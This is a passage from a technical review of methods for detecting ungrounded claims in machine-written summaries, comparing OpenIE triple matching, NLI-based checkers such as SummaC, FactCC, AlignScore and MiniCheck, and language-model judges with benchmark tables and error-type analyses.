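Counting misses as errors would catch (c), but any fact the extractor overlooks in the source could then cause a false alarm. Let r be the extractor's recall, and assume that whether it overlooks a fact in the source is independent of whether it overlooks that fact in the output. A correct triple from the output then has a match in the source with probability r, so the check flags a share 1 − r of the correct triples. At the end-to-end model's recall of 56.2%, it would flag 44% of them, and an output with three correct triples would avoid a false alarm only 18% of the time.

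Extraction errors in the output make this worse, because a spurious triple rarely has a match. If a share p of the extracted triples is correct, a fully grounded output scores about p × r, which is 0.40 with the published precision and 0.53 with the corrected one.

In practice, the extractor's misses in the source and the summary are unlikely to be fully independent. When a summary copies a sentence, the extractor will usually find the fact in both texts or in neither, so copied facts cause fewer false alarms than the formula predicts. The reduction is smaller for reworded facts.

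Keeping the filter also makes the metric miss more errors. A wrong birth date counts as an error only if the extractor finds a birth date in both texts, which has probability r², where r is the extractor's recall. At a recall of 56.2%, the filtered metric would catch about 32% of such errors, compared with 56% without the filter.

Zhu and colleagues report that for UniLM, a pretrained model that summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of correct hits was 60.0% without the misses and 39.6% with them, which implies that about a third of the triples were misses. Human raters nevertheless gave UniLM's summaries an average of 2.65 out of 3 for consistency with the article, probably because many of the misses were correct facts in different words. The paper reports a correlation of 0.43 between its matching rate and the human ratings.

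*MQAG* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested OpenIE triple matching against the source, with no filter, alongside an early entailment model. On 2,500 heavily reworded XSum summaries, triple matching had a Pearson correlation of 0.02 with ratings of groundedness, and the entailment model had 0.36. On 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, which copy more from the article, triple matching had 0.38 and the entailment model 0.16. Triple matching was also much better at ranking 15 podcast summarisers, but the entailment model did better in four of the six comparisons.

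### Why OpenIE triples rarely match

Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *BenchIE*, measured how many ways the same fact can be written as a triple. Two annotators listed every acceptable triple for each fact in 300 English sentences, which produced 136,357 triples for 1,350 facts, or about 101 per fact. Many of these differ only in small words such as "a" or "such", which a program can strip out. Chinese has no articles, and the Chinese version has only about five triples per fact. Other differences are harder to remove, for example when part of the object moves into the relation.

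Gashteovski and colleagues then tested six widely used OpenIE systems, counting any triple on the list as correct. Precision ranged from 11% to 50% and recall from 9% to 28%. Stanford OpenIE, which Zhu and colleagues used, had a precision of 11% and a recall of 16%. Most errors were in the object, which determines whether a triple that gets through the filter passes Goodrich and colleagues' metric.

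Later systems try to make the matching more tolerant. Pagnoni and colleagues built an OpenIE baseline that turns the parts of each triple into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues, 2026) keeps exact matching but first normalises the triples: it reduces verbs to their base form, looks for the agent of a passive sentence and adds "not_" to negated verbs. These steps address real causes of failed matches, but the published algorithm also reduces most names to a single word, so Marta Keller and Paul Keller would both become "keller".

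### How well language models extract triples in 2025 and 2026

Language models have improved extraction considerably, but the results depend on how much of the task the models have to do. In the easiest version, the model receives a sentence with two marked entities and chooses the relation between them from a list. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) ran this test on seven general datasets in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*. Without examples, GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.66. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.84 after training on the task, and a Qwen model with half a billion reached 0.83.

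Those scores probably understate what the large models can do. Both ran at default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no extended reasoning, and an answer counted only if it matched the expected label exactly. Scores also vary with the list of relations. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 on a dataset with five relations and 0.53 on one with 41. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026), OpenAI's o1 reached 0.89 on biomedical sentences with one example in the prompt.

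A grounding check has to identify entities as well as relations, and many errors arise in identifying the entities. *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model given no examples got the relation right in 56% of English cases, but the relation and both entities right in only 32%. Most of the difference came from where the model drew entity boundaries. Exact matching would reject such triples even if a human reader accepted them.

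Prompted language models do even worse at extracting relations from whole documents. *DOREMI* (2026) tested a GPT model by asking for all the relations between a list of entities at once. The model's F1 was about 8% on one benchmark and 6% on Re-DocRED, a corrected version of it. In *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025), a language model also had to find the entities, and its F1 for relations on Re-DocRED was 3%. Part of the failure was technical, since the score rose to 7% on the documents for which the system produced valid output. *GLiDRE* (2025), a small model trained for document-level extraction, reached 78% on Re-DocRED. The low scores therefore reflect prompting a model with a long list of relations, without training it for the task, more than the difficulty of the documents.

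Language models do much better when they can word the facts freely. In *SocraticKG* (2026), five annotators checked triples from three documents against the text and judged 88% of those from a simple extraction prompt correct. *AFCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to extract facts from Wikipedia, with separate prompts for prose, lists, tables and numbers, and a second pass to remove unsupported facts. On 500 articles that the researchers checked themselves, precision was 94.1% and recall 87.6%. Recall for facts in lists and tables was 82.4%, compared with 48.7% for a single-pass extractor that ignored page structure.

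A recall of 87.6% is far above the 2019 figure of 56.2%, though the two come from different tasks. By the earlier formula, an unfiltered check would still flag about 12% of correct facts, and a grounded output with ten facts would have a 73% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering that chance to 10% would require a recall of about 99%.

Even that calculation assumes that the model always extracts a given fact in the same words. The facts that Wang and colleagues extract can contain negations, conditions and whole clauses, such as the statement that a researcher found no published evidence for a therapy. They can therefore express claims that a fixed list of relations would miss, but, as with OpenIE, the same fact can be worded in many ways.

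## Checking entailment sentence by sentence: SummaC and its successors

In principle, an entailment checker can recognise a reworded fact, a swapped role or a dropped "not" without extracting entities or relations, but the first attempts to use one on summaries failed.

### Why early entailment checks failed on summaries

Kryscinski and colleagues trained BERT, a small pretrained language model, on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset. They then gave it whole news articles as premises and single summary sentences as hypotheses. Its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing. Training it on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, gave the same result.

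Laban and colleagues attribute such failures to length. NLI datasets consist mostly of sentence pairs, while a news article can run to 50 sentences or more. In one of their examples, an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. When the model compared the article and summary one sentence pair at a time, the third sentence never scored above 0.04.

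A sentence-level test supports the same conclusion. Each item paired one article sentence with a correct and an incorrect claim, and the model had to score the correct claim higher. The best older NLI model failed on 32.4% of the items, and FactCC, a checker that Kryscinski and colleagues built for summaries, failed on 30.0%. But on whole articles, FactCC was 22 points ahead of the NLI models. The two tests used different NLI models, so the comparison is rough.

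Besides length, the training data was probably also a problem. Kryscinski and colleagues removed every neutral example from MNLI and FEVER before training their NLI models. The models learned to tell entailment from contradiction, but their training data included no claims that the premise doesn't mention, and many ungrounded sentences make such claims.

### How SummaC scores a summary

SummaC, the method of Laban and colleagues, splits the source into M sentences and the output into N. It runs an NLI model on all M × N pairs, with the source sentence as the premise, and puts the entailment probabilities in a matrix. For the summary with the unsupported third sentence, the matrix is:

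| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest score** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The zero-shot version, SummaC-ZS, needs no further training. It takes the highest score in each column, which belongs to the source sentence that best supports that summary sentence, and averages these scores:

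score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. The example scores (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence, it would score 0.985.

Averaging can obscure an unsupported sentence in a long output. If nine sentences scored 0.98 and a tenth scored 0.04, the average would still be 0.89. Using the lowest score instead would prevent this, but when Laban and colleagues tried it, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. NLI models make mistakes, and under that rule a single mistaken low score is enough for a grounded summary to be classified as unsupported.

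Taking the highest score in a column is also risky, because one false match anywhere in a long source makes an unsupported sentence look supported. The second version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses the whole column, counting how many scores fall into each of 50 equal bins. With only five bins, the first column above would become (2, 0, 1, 0, 1): two scores below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. A small learned layer with one weight per bin turns the counts into a score for the sentence, and SummaC-Conv averages the sentence scores. Laban and colleagues trained those weights on 10,000 artificial examples from the FactCC project and left the NLI model unchanged.

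### FactCC and dependency arcs

Kryscinski and colleagues had approached the problem differently, keeping the whole article as the premise and changing the training data. In their view, comparing single sentences is not enough, because a summary sentence can combine several parts of an article, and pronouns link an article's sentences to each other.

The training examples were sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles, altered by rule. Translating a sentence into another language and back gave a correct paraphrase. For incorrect claims, a program replaced a name or number with another from the same article, changed a pronoun, or added or removed "not". It also duplicated or deleted random words so that the checker would tolerate clumsy text. This produced about a million examples, half of them incorrect. After training on them, BERT reached 74% on 503 hand-labelled summary sentences.

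A rule can only produce the kinds of errors that somebody has thought of. Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for a person to spot but hard to generate by rule. FactCC also checks one summary sentence at a time, so it misses errors that depend on another sentence in the summary, such as events in the wrong order.

Dependency-arc entailment (DAE), which Goyal and Durrett introduced in 2020, is closer to triple matching. A dependency parser links the words of a sentence by grammatical relations, called arcs. In output (c), "Norvik Systems bought Halden Group", one arc marks Norvik Systems as the subject of "bought". Triple matching looks for the same words in the source, whereas DAE uses a trained model to judge whether the source supports each arc. In principle, DAE can therefore catch swapped roles, and it doesn't need a list of relations.

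### Results on six datasets

Laban and colleagues tested these methods and a simple name-overlap check on their six datasets of machine-written news summaries, so name matching and entailment can be compared on the same data. QuestEval, also in the table, generates questions from the summary and the article and compares the answers obtained from each text.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Articles per minute |
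|---|---|---|
| Name overlap | 56.8% | 55,900 |
| NLI model on whole articles | 61.3% | 6,200 |
| FactCC | 62.8% | 13,900 |
| DAE | 64.2% | 755 |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | 23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 72.1% | 435 |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4% | 433 |

Name overlap came last, 17.6 points behind SummaC-Conv, though it was well over a hundred times faster. It did best on the summaries of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues annotated, which often add names from outside the article. There it scored 63.3%, ahead of SummaC-ZS (58.4%) and close to SummaC-Conv (66.4%).

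FactCC scored 75.9% on its own project's test set but 59.4% on FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues' dataset, so its error detection did not carry over well. SummaC-Conv may have a milder form of the same problem. It was trained on FactCC's artificial data and did best on the FactCC test set, at 89.5%. On another dataset, the learned layer lowered accuracy from the zero-shot version's 70.4% to 64.7%.

A further experiment by Laban and colleagues complicates the explanation based on length. With an NLI model trained only on MNLI, splitting both texts into sentences raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits in which a small change to the evidence often reverses the verdict, balanced accuracy was 72.1% whether or not the texts were split. Splitting compensates for a weak NLI model, but better training data can too.

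### Large NLI models and question answering in TRUE

*TRUE* extended the comparison beyond summaries to dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase. Its strongest NLI model had 11 billion parameters and was trained on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples. The model processed the source and the output whole. It averaged an AUROC of 0.815, almost the same as SummaC-ZS at 0.814. FactCC averaged 0.667 and plain word overlap 0.638. These averages exclude FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model was trained on data from both.

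The other strong method was Q², which generates questions from an output and checks whether the source gives the same answers. From output (b), "Bergen Group bought Norvik Systems in 2019", it could generate "Who bought Norvik Systems in 2019?". A question-answering model then answers from the source, and an NLI model compares that answer, "Halden Group", with "Bergen Group". Q² had an average AUROC of 0.807.

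The methods made different mistakes. Averaging the scores of Q², the ANLI model and SummaC-ZS raised AUROC to 0.860. In 85% of the cases where the combination was right and at least one method was wrong, only one of the three was wrong. The combined check takes longer to run because it uses all three methods, and question answering was the slowest method in the SummaC tests.

Some apparent failures were errors in the human labels. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 examples where all three methods disagreed with the human label and found that the label was wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 labels were wrong.

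### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore, from 2023, kept SummaC-ZS's way of combining scores but gave the model more text at once. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) explain in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), compares each output sentence with every chunk, and averages the sentences' best scores. Its model has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase.

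Wang, Kulkarni and Qi also ran name overlap and SummaC-Conv on three collections of datasets. One collection, SummEdits, contains summaries into which GPT-3.5 introduced inconsistencies. The figures are average AUROC.

| Method | SummaC news datasets | TRUE | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name overlap | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| AlignScore | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

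SummaC-Conv did well on older summaries, but on the edited summaries in SummEdits it was hardly better than matching names. AlignScore's performance dropped only slightly.

AlignScore could misjudge small changes to names and numbers. It gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze". Its score for a claim about mountains fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when the claim gave their height as "2000 ft" and the source had "2,000 ft". Wang, Kulkarni and Qi trained a successor on about a tenth as much data, which they cleaned and supplemented with examples containing altered names and numbers. AUROC on altered names rose from 0.64 to 0.85, though the test items came from the same procedure as the new training examples.

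Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, aimed at claims whose evidence lies in several sentences. Output (f), that Norvik Systems was sold eight years after it was founded, is a claim of this type. Their first method of making training data works backwards from a claim:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into small facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
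3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences in its own words, which gives a grounded example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If the remaining information no longer supports the fact, this gives an ungrounded example.

The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage, a program removes one sentence of the passage at a time, and GPT-4 checks whether the rest still supports each fact in the summary. Both methods produce near-identical documents with opposite labels, so a model can't classify them correctly just by matching topics or names.

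Tang and colleagues needed only 14,000 such examples, plus 21,000 from ANLI. Without the artificial examples, their best model's accuracy dropped from 74.7% to 59.9%. In a sample of 80, about a fifth of the labels differed from the consensus of three human annotators.

For testing, they combined ten human-labelled datasets, mostly of text written by recent language models, into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Every checker had to use a fixed threshold in the middle of its score range. The table converts each checker's total cost to dollars per 1,000 claims.

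| Checker in 2024 | Average balanced accuracy | Approximate cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 64.9% | $0.02 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | $0.07 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.02 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | $0.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $12.70 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $8.20 |

SummaC-Conv scored 71.3% with a threshold tuned for each dataset and 62.1% with the fixed threshold, a drop of 9.2 points. MiniCheck dropped only 0.4 points.

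Tang and colleagues also tried dividing each sentence into facts and checking them one by one. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but MiniCheck's fell by 1.4. Since a sentence typically contains two to four facts, this took about two to four times as much computation.

### Language models as judges

GPT-4's row in the table comes from the simplest way to use a large language model as a checker, which is to give it the source and the claim and ask whether the source supports the claim. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) concluded that such checkers usually correlate best with human judgement.

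Letting the judge reason before it answers can help a lot. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on cleaned labels from LLM-AggreFact and one other dataset, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded claims. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.8 without reasoning and 84.4 with it. GPT-4o scored 76.1, o3 82.1 and GPT-4.1 83.0. Their own model, also called FaithLens, has 8 billion parameters and explains its verdicts. They report that it outperformed o3 and GPT-5.2.

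A judge can also learn from human annotations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, which shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. In the main test, the judge saw nine annotated summaries before assessing a tenth, and it outperformed existing detectors. This method suits a benchmark that reuses the same articles for every new model, but it does not help with a new document that has no annotated summaries.

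Scores also vary by benchmark. In *InFi-Check* (2026), GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 90% on the paper's own benchmark and 77% on FRANK.

### Where the best checkers stand in 2026

By late 2024, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* had added an eleventh dataset and ranked a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model first. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports that the model scored 77.4% and responded in about 0.2 seconds.

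The leaders in November 2026 are mostly decision models, which choose an answer from a fixed list and give it a probability, without writing any text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compare their own system with the published leaders. The last column covers one of the eleven datasets, a set of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

| System | Average balanced accuracy | CNN/Daily Mail summaries |
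|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% |
| Nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 63.9% |

The order means little, since the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. The gain over 2024's 77.4% is also small, given how much language models improved in that time. Faulty labels probably hold the scores down. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 scored 59% in 2024, and the 2026 leaders score between 59% and 61%. On the cleaned labels that Si and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 80. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain the 20-point gap.

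GauntletScore uses two decision models to check every claim, whole and in parts, and adds a large language model unless both classify the claim as supported with high confidence. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. Its advantage is largest on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which have several sentences and often only one wrong detail. It caught 33 of the 57 ungrounded summaries, compared with 21 for one of its decision models alone. Of the 15 cases that only the full system got right, eight depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time, so SummaC's basic step is still useful, at least when applied to the summary.

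Averaged over the eleven datasets, GauntletScore catches 77.2% of ungrounded claims and wrongly flags 18.1% of grounded ones. If one claim in ten is ungrounded, it would raise 77 correct flags and 163 false alarms per 1,000 claims, a precision of 32%. The decision model alone catches only 66.6% of ungrounded claims, but it wrongly flags 10.9% of grounded ones, so its precision would be 40%. If the labels are right, even the best checker on this benchmark would raise more false alarms than correct flags in ordinary use.

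Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set. The two systems differed more clearly in cost than in accuracy. Jev scored 73.3% at $0.05 per 1,000 claims, and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% at $8.93, about what GPT-4 had cost in 2024. With so few claims, each score could be off by about five points.

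GPT-6 Astra detected 86% of the ungrounded claims, and Jev detected 77%. The published counts imply that GPT-6 Astra also wrongly flagged about 27% of the grounded claims, against 18% for Jev. Do Rosario and Atef tried sending GPT-6 Astra only the claims that Jev classified with low confidence. This cut the cost to $2.92 with no loss of accuracy, but sending the same share of claims, chosen at random, worked about as well.

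This test probably understates what GPT-6 Astra can do. The prompt asked for only a verdict, and at the low effort setting the model did no reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. At the high setting it used a median of only 21 reasoning tokens, and its score rose by 0.3 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with reasoning, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra would score higher, at a higher price, if the prompt invited it to reason.

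### The six Norvik outputs

An ideal checker would score the two grounded outputs, (a) and (f), near 1 and the other four near 0. Real checkers fall short in several ways.

**Evidence in several sentences.** SummaC could wrongly flag even (a), the simplest of the six. The source sentence about the sale mentions only "the company", so on its own it does not entail that Halden Group bought Norvik Systems. Reading the source in blocks of two sentences would put the name and the sale together. Laban and colleagues tried such blocks, but SummaC-Conv's accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 74.7%, so few summaries in their datasets can have depended on reading two sentences together. AlignScore's chunks would hold the entire Norvik story, but in a longer report the name and the sale could fall into different chunks. MiniCheck is trained to combine evidence from several sentences, but Tang and colleagues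 note that their benchmark does not test evidence that lies far apart or in different documents.

**Arithmetic.** Neither the SummaC datasets nor LLM-AggreFact has separate results for claims that require a calculation, so there is no good estimate of how often checkers accept a claim like (f). Simply comparing the numbers in a claim with those in the source is not a reliable alternative. GauntletScore includes a rule that does this, and where that rule decided the verdict, it was right about a fifth of the time, rejecting 29 ungrounded claims and 107 grounded ones.

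In TRUE, all three leading methods became less accurate once the source exceeded 200 tokens, including SummaC-ZS, which processes the source sentence by sentence. The effect is smaller but still present in GauntletScore, whose balanced accuracy is 81% for sources under 200 words, 76% for those between 400 and 799 words and 77% for longer ones. Part of the difference may come from the datasets, since not every dataset has sources of every length.

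A checker that relied only on shared words would pass the swapped roles in (c) and the lost negation in (e), and might well fail (f). TRUE tests this weakness with PAWS, a set of sentence pairs in which swapped words often change the meaning. In one pair, Tommy Lee and Michael Beinhorn trade places as producer and drummer. Plain word overlap had an AUROC of 0.51 on PAWS, compared with 0.86 for the ANLI model and 0.90 for Q², so both methods do more than compare vocabulary.

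There are still signs in 2026 that checkers treat unfamiliar wording as evidence of error and familiar wording as evidence of support. The summaries of BBC articles in LLM-AggreFact reword their sources heavily, and on these GauntletScore wrongly flags 35% of the grounded claims and catches 85% of the ungrounded ones. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, it wrongly flags 5% and catches 58%. The decision model alone shows the same pattern, wrongly flagging 24% and catching 75% on the BBC summaries, compared with 3% and 37% on the others. These figures are consistent with a bias towards familiar wording, although the two sets also differ in length and in their typical errors.

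## Which errors each method caught in 2,250 annotated summaries

Balanced accuracy measures how often a checker is right, but not which errors it misses. FRANK, a dataset that Pagnoni and colleagues released in 2021, records the type of each error, so we can use it to see whether OpenIE matching, FactCC and DAE catch the same types.

### The annotations

Nine systems, ranging from recurrent networks with no pretraining to BART, wrote the summaries. Five summarised the same 250 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and four summarised 250 BBC articles from XSum.

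Three crowd workers judged each of the 4,942 sentences. They first decided whether the sentence was factual according to the article. If it wasn't, they chose one or more of the seven error types in the table below. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and Pagnoni and colleagues inserted altered sentences throughout the task to catch careless work.

Ninety-one percent of the workers agreed with the majority on whether a sentence contained an error. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.58. It was only 0.39 for the type of error, even among sentences that all three workers considered faulty. Workers often overlooked wrong references, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to, probably because someone who has just read the article knows whom "she" means. They also confused wrong relations with content absent from the source. The majority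 verdict agreed closely with an expert's on a sample of 20 summaries (kappa 0.86).

About 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained at least one error. The table gives the share of faulty summaries with each type of error, for three of the systems and for all nine together. The columns can add up to more than 100% because a summary can have more than one type of error.

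| Error type | Recurrent network, CNN/DailyMail | BART, CNN/DailyMail | BERT-based system, XSum | All nine systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | 11% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong entity | 46% | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| Wrong circumstance | 13% | 8% | 23% | 13% |
| Wrong reference | 15% | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| False link | 5% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Absent from source | 14% | 17% | 38% | 27% |
| Ungrammatical | 24% | 17% | 3% | 12% |

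XSum summaries have only one sentence, which leaves almost no room for wrong references or false links. BART made far fewer errors than the recurrent network, and a larger share of its faulty summaries had a wrong reference. But BART's column covers at most about 60 faulty summaries, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

### Why Pagnoni and colleagues used partial correlation

An invented example with two systems and four summaries shows how a metric can do well across systems and still fail within each one:

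| Summary | Human score | Metric score | Human score minus system average | Metric score minus system average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, first | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| System A, second | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| System B, first | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| System B, second | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The Pearson correlation between the two score columns is 0.80, even though the metric scores the worse summary higher within each system. The partial correlation, calculated after subtracting the average for each combination of system and dataset, is −1.

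FEQA, a check based on question answering, showed a similar pattern in the real data. Its scores rose with human judgement across the whole collection but hardly at all within any one system, and its partial correlation was 0.00. The subtraction also discards any real ability to tell a good summariser from a bad one, but that matters less for a grounding check, which has to judge single outputs.

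### Agreement with human judgement

| Method | All data: Pearson | All data: Spearman | CNN/DailyMail: Pearson | CNN/DailyMail: Spearman | XSum: Pearson | XSum: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| OpenIE matching | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

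All of these correlations are low. FactCC's Pearson correlation of 0.20 means that its scores account for about 4% of the variation in human scores within a system. OpenIE matching did no better overall than ROUGE-1, which doesn't use the article at all. OpenIE matching was also fairly tolerant, since it counted two triples as equivalent if the embeddings of their subjects, relations and objects each had a similarity above 0.6.

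FactCC did much better on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. Its training sentences came from CNN/DailyMail and didn't include the kind of invented content that is common in XSum. DAE accepted only 128 tokens for article and summary together, so with the longer articles it judged many summaries without most of the source.

The Spearman correlation of −0.45 for OpenIE on XSum, which would mean that better summaries tended to get lower scores, may be partly an artefact. An XSum summary has one sentence, so its human score is 0 or 1, and about 92% of the scores are 0. After the subtraction, all the faulty summaries from one system share the same slightly negative value, which differs between systems. Ranking these values for Spearman's coefficient can bring back the differences between systems that the subtraction should have removed. The Pearson correlation of 0.00 is more reliable and means that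 OpenIE matching gave no useful information about XSum summaries.

The original paper also reported correlations near zero for BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in the summary and the article. In July 2021 the researchers corrected an error in those results. BERTScore's precision variant then had the highest Pearson correlation of all the metrics, while FactCC kept the highest Spearman correlation.

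### Results by type of error

To find out which errors a metric responds to, Pagnoni and colleagues recalculated its correlation while leaving out one group of errors. If the correlation drops, the metric was responding to that group.

OpenIE matching was most sensitive to errors in who did what, when and where (wrong relations, entities and circumstances). ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, did worst on these and best on the group that includes content absent from the source, since invented content usually brings new words. FactCC detected both groups well, which explains its overall lead. It barely detected wrong references and false links, even though its training data included swapped pronouns. DAE was the metric most sensitive to those errors, while both question-answering checks correlated negatively with them.

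These groups are too broad to answer some questions about the Norvik outputs. The wrong buyer in (b), the swapped roles in (c) and the wrong price in (d) all belong to the same group, so OpenIE's result could come from detecting wrong names alone. A correlation also doesn't measure what share of the errors a check finds.

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) measured recall, the share of errors a checker catches, on summaries with only one type of error. They separated intrinsic errors (misused source material) from extrinsic errors (added material), and errors in noun phrases from errors in predicates. The table gives recall for the two versions of SummaC and for an early ChatGPT that answered yes or no.

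| Error type | Dataset | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, noun phrase | CNN/DailyMail | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| | XSum | 50% | 54% | 83% |
| Intrinsic, predicate | CNN/DailyMail | 72% | 65% | 45% |
| | XSum | 58% | 63% | 86% |
| Extrinsic, noun phrase | CNN/DailyMail | 82% | 76% | 63% |
| | XSum | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| Extrinsic, predicate | CNN/DailyMail | 72% | 60% | 53% |
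| | XSum | 48% | 61% | 83% |

The dataset mattered at least as much as the type of error. SummaC-ZS caught 82% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries whose only fault was an invented noun phrase, but 49% of such summaries in XSum. ChatGPT had high recall on XSum, but its balanced accuracy there was between 60% and 69%, so it probably also flagged around half of the grounded summaries.

Tang and colleagues left FRANK out of this comparison because its error types do not fit the scheme. FRANK's "entity error", for example, covers both a wrong name taken from the article and a name found nowhere in it. Tang and colleagues also found 98 XSum summaries whose labels in FRANK contradicted those from Maynez and colleagues, and relabelled them by hand. Some of the weak correlations in FRANK may therefore come from the labels.

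### Names, triples and semantic roles side by side

FRANK did not test name overlap. *Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries* (Fischer, Remus and Biemann, 2022) compared it with OpenIE matching, entailment and semantic role labelling. A role labeller marks who did what to whom, when and where, and should assign the same roles to an active sentence and its passive version.

The first two columns of results below are Pearson correlations with human scores. The XSum set has 2,000 summaries from the four systems that FRANK also used for XSum, and SummEval has 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, all of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The last column shows how often the method scored a correct summary sentence higher than an incorrect one, across 373 source sentences with one of each.

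| Method | XSum | SummEval | Correct sentence scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name overlap | 0.25 | 0.12 | 29.5% |
| OpenIE matching | 0.17 | 0.10 | 49.0% |
| Semantic roles | 0.39 | 0.13 | 69.4% |
| Question answering | 0.23 | 0.13 | 71.9% |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.17 | 77.5% |
| Entailment | 0.37 | 0.22 | 88.5% |

Name overlap scored below the 50% expected from guessing because ties counted as wrong. In almost every pair, the names in both sentences also appeared in the source, so the two sentences tied. Breaking ties at random would raise the method's score to at most 65%. Entailment did better than the crowd workers who had taken the same test, at 83.9%.

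Methods that count words have an advantage in the XSum column, because the human score there is roughly the share of words that annotators did not mark as wrong. One source reported that Russia had suspended sanctions against Turkey, but the summary said Moscow was imposing them. Fischer and colleagues counted the entailment score of 0% as too low because most of the words were right, although a grounding check should reject that summary. Fischer and colleagues also developed their methods on the XSum data, which is another reason to give the other two columns more weight.

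For each method, Fischer and colleagues examined 50 cases in which it scored too high and 50 in which it scored too low. Half of the overly high name-overlap scores came from summaries with no names, which received 100% by default. The overly low scores usually resulted from the recogniser missing important entities, partly because the summaries were in lower case. Many OpenIE triples left out the important part. For example, the triple for a man found guilty of murder was (a man, has been, found).

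### Why two studies disagree about semantic roles

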